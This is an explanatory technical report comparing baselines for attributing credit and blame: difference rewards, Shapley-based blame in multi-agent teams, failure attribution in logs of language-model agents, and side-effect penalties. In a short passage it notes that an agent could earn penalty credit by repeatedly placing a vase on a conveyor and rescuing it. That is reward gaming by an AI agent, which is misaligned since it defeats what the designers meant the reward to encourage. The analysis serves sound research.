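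Difference rewards have done better than both a shared reward and a COMA-style critic in at least one recent test. Moghaddasi built a simulator called FLARE, in which four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a randomly spreading fire. The simulator can replay any moment with the same random events, so it can calculate exactly how much burning an agent's action prevented in that step. Over eight training runs, the average burn score was 20.9% with difference rewards, compared with 26.6% with a shared reward, and difference rewards did better in every matched pair of runs. The COMA-style critic did no better than the shared reward.

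Moghaddasi then replayed each possible action to the end of the fire to check the credit that four trained critics had assigned. The critics predicted the team's total reward well, but their credits for single actions were 9 to 42 times too large. As with leave-one-out values for training data, small errors in two large numbers can exceed the difference between them. The critics also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, though these can do quite different things. Even with 256 replays for each action, the results were too noisy to establish the correct ranking. The study suggests that a well-chosen baseline is of little use if it is poorly estimated, but the result may not hold for every task, since COMA outperformed similar methods in battles in the video game StarCraft in 2017.

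Exact difference rewards also have gaps. In FLARE, an agent earns nothing for treating cells that a teammate treats in the same way, just as a duplicate dataset has a leave-one-out value of zero. A crew that blocks an aircraft's water drop by moving too close loses no credit at that step, because the calculation holds fixed which drops took place.

Tasks that need several agents at once cause the opposite problem. If a box takes three robots to lift and only one has arrived, removing that robot doesn't change the team's result, so it gets no credit for being in the right place. A 2016 method called D++ instead adds imaginary copies of the robot and measures how much the team's result improves.

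### Blame for a team's shortfall

After a failure, people usually want to know how much better the team could have done, not how it would have done with a default action. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) therefore compare the agents' actual policies with better ones in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. The total blame to divide is the gap between the team's expected reward and the highest expected reward it could have achieved. For any group S of agents, Δ(S) is the most the team's expected reward could have increased if only the members of S had changed their policies.

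They test five rules for turning these gains into blame:

- Marginal contribution blames each agent for what it could have gained by changing alone.
- The Shapley and Banzhaf values average the extra gain from letting the agent change too, each with its usual weights.
- Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than that group could have gained.
- Average participation, their own proposal, splits each group's possible gain equally among the members who can make a difference, then averages over groups.

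In one experiment, four agents each choose between two actions, and the team does well only if at least m of them choose the second. All four always choose the first. If the team's loss is 1, the definitions give these totals:

| Agents needed (m) | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
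| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.07 |

If any one of the four agents could have prevented the whole loss alone, marginal contribution assigns full blame to each of them, so the total blame is four times the loss. It assigns no blame if prevention required two or more agents, because no agent acting alone would have made a difference.

The Shapley value looks best here because its total is always right, but it can punish an agent for doing better. Suppose robot 1 in a two-robot team makes a mistake, and robot 2 can either follow the original plan or work around the mistake:

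| | Robot 2 follows the plan | Robot 2 works around the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 makes the mistake | 2 | 4 |
| Robot 1 works correctly | 10 | 4 |

Robot 2 helps the team by working around robot 1's mistake. But robot 2's Shapley blame rises from 1 to 3, because the workaround would have kept the team from reaching 10 even if robot 1 had worked correctly. Under marginal contribution, robot 2's blame falls from 2 to 0, and under average participation it falls from 2 to 1. A robot trained to minimise its Shapley blame would follow the plan and leave the team with 2.

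Triantafyllou and colleagues ran a simulation in which one agent could override another's moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. Under both the Shapley and Banzhaf values, the overriding agent was not blamed least when it responded best to its partner's actual behaviour.

They also proved that no rule can satisfy both performance monotonicity and three of the Shapley value's axioms (efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition, which they call invariance). Performance monotonicity means that an agent doesn't get more blame for a policy that does at least as well, given what the others do.

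The two-robot example is enough to show the conflict. If both 4s in the table were 2s, robot 2's choice would not affect the actual result. When robot 2 follows the plan, changing its choice would never improve the result, so invariance requires its blame to be 0. When it uses the workaround, neither robot can improve the result alone, but together they could gain 8, so symmetry and efficiency require each robot's blame to be 4. Yet robot 2 performs equally well in both cases, so performance monotonicity requires its blame to be the same.

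Triantafyllou and colleagues gave up some efficiency by choosing average participation, which also satisfies only a weaker form of performance monotonicity. Their choice makes sense if blame is meant to improve behaviour, but less so if someone has to pay for the whole loss, since average participation would assign only 7% of it when all four agents were needed.

Investigators may also be unsure what an agent's policy was. In the experiments, using a single best guess typically gave some agents too much blame. Assigning each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence protects innocent agents but leaves more of the loss unassigned.

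### Two cars in the snow

Mu and Najib (2026) also use the Shapley value in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, but their players are agents who keep their actual strategies. Mu and Najib assume that all other agents do whatever makes the bad outcome least likely.

In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. If car 1 brakes, it fails to stop 20% of the time, and if car 2 brakes, it fails 60% of the time. They crash if neither stops. In fact, neither car brakes, so a crash is certain. The value function is the probability of a crash:

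| Cars that keep their actual strategy | What the others do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Car 1 | Car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | Car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
| Both | – | 1 |

Car 1's responsibility is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.64. Car 2's is the average of 0.2 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.6, which is 0.24. Car 1 is more responsible because its brakes were more likely to work. The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because even careful driving would have left a 12% chance of a crash. If both cars had braked and still crashed, each would have had zero responsibility.

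The result depends on assuming that the other car would have braked. If we assume it would have braked only half the time, as a careless driver might, the shares fall to 0.36 and 0.16. Car 1 still has the larger share, but nearly half the responsibility for a crash that was certain to happen now goes to neither car, because the baseline now includes careless driving.

Mu and Najib's Shapley calculation starts from the agents who don't change, while Triantafyllou and colleagues' starts from those who do. Both give the same shares because they make the same comparisons with the agents in reverse order. Mu and Najib's method therefore also has the drawback of sometimes giving an agent more blame for working around a partner's mistake.

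### Finding the decisive error in a log

Teams of language-model agents leave a written log of what each agent did, but finding the cause of a failure is still slow. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failed attempts to answer real-world questions by 127 such teams. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the 184 cases in the resulting dataset, Who&When. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

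Each label names the agent and the step responsible for a decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If a log contains several decisive errors, the label refers to the earliest. The experts had slightly different instructions, which were to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find these errors. GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. Random guessing would have scored about 21% for agents and 12% for steps. The models were more useful for spotting patterns. In the one hand-built team, all three methods tested correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures.

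Newer models do much better. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 read each whole log at once and found the decisive step in 45% of failed runs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated tests.

High scores can be misleading, however, because some labels are easy to guess. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a simple method based on word frequencies was correct on 82 of 163 failures, the same number as GPT-4.1. Always guessing the fourth turn was correct on 42 of them.

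The labels may also be the problem. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts independently labeled 289 logs and described what each faulty agent should have done. The experts disagreed about which steps caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one might expect the team to search the web first, while another might think it reasonable to start by writing code. The paper concludes that language models had seemed bad at this task mainly because the benchmarks accepted only one answer. That is probably part of the explanation, but newer models also score much better on single-answer tests, so the older models' limitations must have mattered too.

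Creating failures deliberately can make their labels more reliable. *ReCast* (2026) describes a dataset, Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted an error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. The baseline is the original run, so nobody has to imagine the correct action. But each failure has one planted cause, whereas real logs often contain several mistakes.

### A perfect action, a typical one or none

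The definition of a decisive error does not specify what counts as a correction. Suppose a research agent copies the wrong figure from a scanned table. A checking agent, whose job is to compare figures with their sources, approves it, and a writing agent puts it in the answer. The research agent misreads such tables 90% of the time, while the checking agent normally catches 80% of wrong figures.

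| What replaces the mistaken step | Chance of failure after replacing the research step | Chance of failure after replacing the check | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect action | 0% | 0% | The research agent, whose mistake came first |
| A typical action by the same agent | 18% | 20% | The checking agent |
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | Nobody |

Replacing either mistaken action with a perfect one makes the run succeed, so the research agent gets the blame under the rule that the earliest error counts. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses this kind of correction, replacing one action with the ideal one and then letting the agents continue normally.

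Zhang and colleagues go further and correct all later steps as well. Taken literally, this makes almost any early mistake decisive, even a harmless one, because the rest of the run then goes perfectly. The two definitions can also disagree about overdetermined failures, where either of two errors would ruin the answer. Suppose two research agents each supply a wrong figure. Correcting only one figure doesn't save the run if the other agent still makes its error, so neither error is decisive. If we correct all later steps too, fixing the first figure saves the run, and the first agent gets the blame.

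*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses typical actions as the baseline instead. The method reruns the log many times from a chosen step with the same agents and measures how often the run still fails. A rerun from the research step fails only if the agent repeats its mistake (90%) and the check misses it (20%), so the chance of failure falls from 100% to 18%. But most of that drop comes from giving the checking agent another chance. If we hold its approval fixed, rerunning the research step lowers the chance of failure only to 90%. Shah therefore blames the latest step where rerunning still makes a clear difference, which here is the check.

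Shah also offers a Shapley version for mistakes that cause a failure only in combination. Applied to this log, it gives the research agent 0.06 and the checking agent 0.76. The split is uneven because the research agent's mistake was normal for it and the checking agent's was not. An agent that always makes the same mistake repeats it in every rerun and so never gets any blame, which is a serious weakness if the goal is to find the worst agent.

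If we simply delete a step, the verdict changes again. Without the research step there is no figure to report, and without the check the wrong figure is still reported. The run fails either way, so neither agent gets the blame.

Benchmarks already assign blame differently in cases like this. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) assigns a failure to the point where it becomes inevitable. If a verifier should have caught an earlier agent's false claim and didn't, the paper labels the verifier as the source of the failure. A model trained on these labels could be marked wrong for the same answer on a benchmark that assigns failures to the earliest error.

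The right replacement for an agent's action depends on what the developer might change. Replacing a research agent's action with a perfect one shows whether a better agent could have saved the run. Replacing it with a typical one shows whether another attempt would probably have worked, and deleting it shows whether the team needs the step at all. *ReplayRCA* (2026) also uses a practical test, crediting a diagnosis if acting on it works, even if it doesn't identify the earliest cause.

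Shah's *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes that anyone who blames a failure on something in the log should normally rerun the agent with that item removed, replaced or attributed to someone else. One rerun is rarely enough, because models that run on a company's servers can give different answers to the same input even at their least random setting. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed replayed exactly. Reruns are also risky when agents can send emails or make payments, so Shah's demonstrations used simulated tools.

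## When two baselines must agree and when they can reverse a verdict

In the cases so far, switching baselines sometimes changed only the size of a score and sometimes turned credit into blame. Simple algebra shows when each can happen. Derivations and numerical examples without a named source are this report's own work, though some of the results are probably already known.

### Splitting value into interaction terms

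We can write any value function v as a sum with one term for each set of items. The term for a single item is its value alone. The term for a larger set T is whatever its value leaves over after we subtract the terms for all the smaller sets inside it:

m(T) = v(T) − Σ m(R)

Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. For simplicity, we assume the empty set is worth 0. The datasets A, A' and B then have single terms of 10, 10 and 3. The duplicates A and A' have a pair term of −10, because together they are worth 10 and their single terms add up to 20. All other terms are zero.

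When item i joins a set S, it adds every term that consists of i and some or none of the members of S, a result that *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) states as a lemma. The three main scores follow from it:

- The leave-one-out value adds up every term containing i, in full.
- The Shapley value adds up the same terms, but divides each by the number of items in its set.
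- The value alone is just the single term m({i}).

The Shapley value splits each term m(T) equally among the members of T because, in a random order, m(T) is credited to whichever member of T arrives last, and each member is equally likely to be last. For A, the three scores are 10 − 10 = 0, 10 − 10/2 = 5, and 10, as before.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses these formulas to sort methods for explaining models. One common method tests a feature's importance by shuffling its values and measuring the loss of accuracy. This method counts the feature's interactions with other features in full, while Shapley-based methods count a share of each.

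### When the scores agree

If every term for two or more items is zero, the three scores agree for every item. Bai and Zhi show that this happens in a linear model of learning when the training examples' features are at right angles to each other, so that no example repeats any part of another. Real training data rarely meets this condition.

The methods can agree even when there are interactions, because interactions can cancel. Suppose each of four datasets is worth 10 alone, any two are worth 21, any three are worth 30, and all four are worth 40. Every dataset scores 10 by all three methods, but a developer who bought two would get 21, not the 20 that their scores add up to.

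If items interact only in pairs, an item's Shapley value is exactly halfway between its leave-one-out value and its value alone. So when those two values have the same sign, or rank two items in the same order, the Shapley value must agree. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) builds a fast substitute for the Shapley value on this midpoint. With 16 features, it needs 34 values of v instead of 65,536. It stayed close to the exact Shapley values on a dataset of California house prices, which suggests that interactions among three or more features mattered little there. But only eight of the features were real, and the rest were random noise, which a good model should mostly ignore.

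The midpoint rule fails when three items interact. Suppose a software agent earns 1 working alone, any two agents together lose 5 because they get in each other's way, and all three together lose only 3 because the third settles some of the other two's conflicts. Each agent has a value alone of 1 and a leave-one-out value of −3 − (−5) = 2, but a Shapley value of −1. Every agent therefore gets credit under the first two measures and blame under the Shapley value.

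### Diminishing and growing returns

Returns diminish when an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. An item then adds least when all the others are present and most when none are. The Shapley value is an average of contributions between these limits, so

leave-one-out value ≤ Shapley value ≤ value alone

*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) gives this proof. If returns grow instead, the same argument reverses both inequalities.

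Both limits matter when Shapley values determine payments. *Compensation Design* (2026) uses the lower limit to show that, if adding contributors never makes the result worse, everyone gets at least what the group would lose without them. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020) concludes from the upper limit that rewards proportional to Shapley values can leave someone worse off than if they had worked alone.

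An example in *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) shows how far apart the scores can be. Three measurements form a chain. Each one after the first equals the previous one plus independent noise, and the outcome equals the third plus more independent noise. Once the third measurement is known, the other two therefore add no information about the outcome.

| Measurement | Leave-one-out value | Shapley value | Value alone |
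|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.83 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 1.83 | 3 |

Every other semivalue, including the Banzhaf value, lies between the same limits. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that an item's average contribution falls as the set it joins gets larger, so moving weight towards larger sets can only lower a score. Either the Shapley or the Banzhaf value can still be the higher of the two. The Shapley value is higher for three copies of A, but the Banzhaf value is higher (0.75 against 0.67) for three items if any single item is worth 1 and any two or all three are worth 2.

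Eslami measures how much the baseline can matter for an item by the difference between its value alone and its leave-one-out value. The difference is 0 for B, so every semivalue gives B a score of 3. It is 10 for A, whose score can be anywhere from 0 to 10. This check takes only two comparisons per item, but it relies on diminishing returns. Without them, a score can fall outside the two limits, as it does for the three quarrelling agents, where the limits are 1 and 2 but the Shapley value is −1.

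### Rankings

Whether two baselines can rank items i and j differently depends on how the two compare as additions to the same sets. A formula from Wang and Jia writes the difference between their scores as a weighted sum of

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})

over all sets S that contain neither. No weight is negative. If i is at least as good an addition as j to every such set, no semivalue can rank j higher. It is even enough for this to hold on average among sets of each size.

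We compare A and B on two sets, the empty set and A'. A is better than B by 10 − 3 = 7 when added to the empty set, but worse by 13 − 10 = 3 when added to A'. The value alone uses only the first comparison, leave-one-out uses only the second, and the Shapley value averages the two, which favors A by (7 − 3)/2 = 2. Only leave-one-out therefore ranks B first.

### Signs

If adding an item never lowers v, every marginal contribution is zero or positive, and so is every average of them. Changing the baseline can still reduce a score to zero or reorder the rankings, but it can't turn credit into blame.

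If marginal contributions are never negative, a Shapley value of zero means that every one of them is zero. A leave-one-out value of zero is much weaker evidence, as the first two measurements in the chain show. Zheng and Raskutti want to find features that a model can do without, so they replace the Shapley average with the smallest marginal contribution. They prove that this picks out the same features as leave-one-out, provided that a feature which adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. This condition fails for two datasets that are valuable only together.

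Interference removes this guarantee. It reversed the sign of C's score in the earlier example with C and D, and it can also reverse both items' signs at once. Suppose each of two drugs lowers a patient's blood pressure by 6 points, but together they lower it by only 4:

v(1) = v(2) = 6 and v(1, 2) = 4

When two drugs are worth 6 each alone but 4 together, each drug's leave-one-out value is 4 − 6 = −2. Its Shapley value is the average of 6 and −2, which is +2. The two values differ because the interaction term is 4 − 12 = −8, and leave-one-out adds all of it to 6 while the Shapley value adds half. If each drug is still worth 6 alone, the two values have opposite signs whenever the pair is worth more than 0 but less than 6.

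The leave-one-out values correctly predict that stopping either drug alone would help by 2 points. But a doctor who acted on both values would stop both drugs and lose the whole 4-point benefit.

Fumagalli and colleagues found a reversal in the other direction in a language model that rates how positive a review is. In the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the word "but" had a negative effect alone and a positive effect under both the Shapley and leave-one-out calculations. It had strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable", which makes sense because "but" signals that the criticism is about to be outweighed.

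### Measuring interactions and disagreement

A developer who finds such a conflict can report the interactions as well as the scores. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, measures the interaction within any group of items. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) writes it as the sum of the Harsanyi dividends of every set that contains the group, each divided by one plus the number of items in that set outside the group. The index for A and A' is −10, which shows a redundancy that can't be seen from their Shapley values of 5 each.

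An interaction index needs a baseline too. With three copies of A, each pair has a term of −10 and the three together have a term of +10. The interaction between two copies is −10 if the third is absent and 0 if it is present, because the third already provides everything they would add. The Shapley interaction index for the pair is −10 + 10/2 = −5.

Other researchers have measured disagreement between whole sets of attributions. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they encountered such disagreement in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey report that, across six methods and four tasks, the paper found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the methods also differ in other ways.

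Rank correlation can also miss the most serious disagreements. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 have a perfect rank correlation with scores of −3, −2 and −1, although every sign has changed. Anyone comparing two baselines should therefore count sign changes separately.

### When the replacement changes v

The conditions so far compare different scores for the same v. A new reference input changes v itself, which is why integrated gradients could give a feature opposite signs under two references that both scored zero.

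Fumagalli and colleagues prove that different replacements for missing features agree under some conditions. If the model is linear, filling in missing features from a whole population gives the same result as filling them in from its average member, because a linear model's average output is its output for the average input. The same is true of a model like x₁ × x₂ if the features are independent. For the input (1, 1), the attribution to x₁ averages 0 over the four references (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2), and it is also 0 when their average, (1, 1), is the only reference. With only (2, 0) and (0, 2), the features are no longer independent and the results differ.

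### Penalties

Side-effect penalties need separate treatment because the agent chooses its actions in response to them. Let V(s) measure how good a state s is, for example by how many options it leaves open, and let s′ be the baseline state. If the penalty at each step is the plain difference V(s′) − V(s), the agent's total over the whole task is

Σ [ r + β × V(s) ] − β × Σ V(s′)

If s′ doesn't depend on the agent's actions, the last sum is the same for every plan, so it can't change which plan is best. Subtracting a baseline in training leaves the ranking of actions unchanged for the same reason. The argument also holds with discounting, but the length of the task must be fixed, because otherwise the agent could change the last sum by finishing early.

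With a plain difference, the starting-state and inaction baselines lead to the same behaviour as having no baseline at all. This is a drawback because the agent is rewarded for keeping V high, and Krakovna and colleagues showed in their work on future tasks that such a reward leads to interference.

Counting only losses allows the baseline to matter, as an identity in the same paper shows:

max( V(s′) − V(s), 0 ) = V(s′) − min( V(s), V(s′) )

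The agent still can't affect the first term on the right, and the second is the capped credit of the future-tasks method.

Suppose V is 6 while a dish of sushi is uneaten and 5 after a person eats it. V(s′) is then 6 for the starting state and 5 for inaction. The penalties are:

| Penalty | Starting state: leaves the dish | Starting state: takes it | Inaction: leaves the dish | Inaction: takes it |
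|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Losses only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute difference | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a plain difference, taking the dish is better by 1 under both baselines. If the penalty counts only losses, the inaction baseline removes the reason to take it. Under that baseline, an absolute penalty gives the agent a reason to leave the dish alone, but in the vase experiment it also gave the agent a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

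A stepwise baseline breaks the condition in another way, because s′ depends on what the agent did earlier. With a plain difference and no rollouts, an agent could repeatedly put a vase on a conveyor belt and earn credit for taking it off just before it fell.

The formula for expected harm also counts only losses. If gains could offset losses, changing the default action would add the same amount to every action's score, so the choice of default couldn't change which action looked least harmful.

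The table applies these conditions to the main cases.

| Case | What the baselines replace | Source of disagreement | Kind of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate training data | One example, with all or only some of the others present | Redundancy | A positive value falls to zero, and rankings flip |
| Books in *Kadrey v. Meta* | One book or all books | Redundancy | A negligible loss becomes a large one |
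| Two conflicting drugs | One drug, with the other present or absent | Interference between the drugs | Credit becomes blame |
| Explaining a prediction | A feature's value | Different reference inputs | Credit becomes blame |
| Part of a language model | The part's activity | A constant output that zero removes and the mean keeps | An essential part looks unimportant |
| Sushi on a belt | Everything since the start, or only the agent's actions | Changes the agent didn't cause | The agent takes the dish instead of leaving it |
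| Car at a red light | All the agent's actions, or only the last | A baseline that moves with the agent | Running the light beats stopping |
| Harm from a treatment | The chosen treatment | Different defaults, with gains ignored | A harmless treatment becomes a harmful one |
| An 11–0 vote | One vote, before or after other votes change | Redundancy | A vote that was not a cause becomes one |
| Training a team | One agent's action | Different default actions | Credit becomes blame, but the ranking of actions stays the same |
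| A team's failed run | The mistaken step | A perfect, typical or missing replacement | Blame moves to another agent or disappears |
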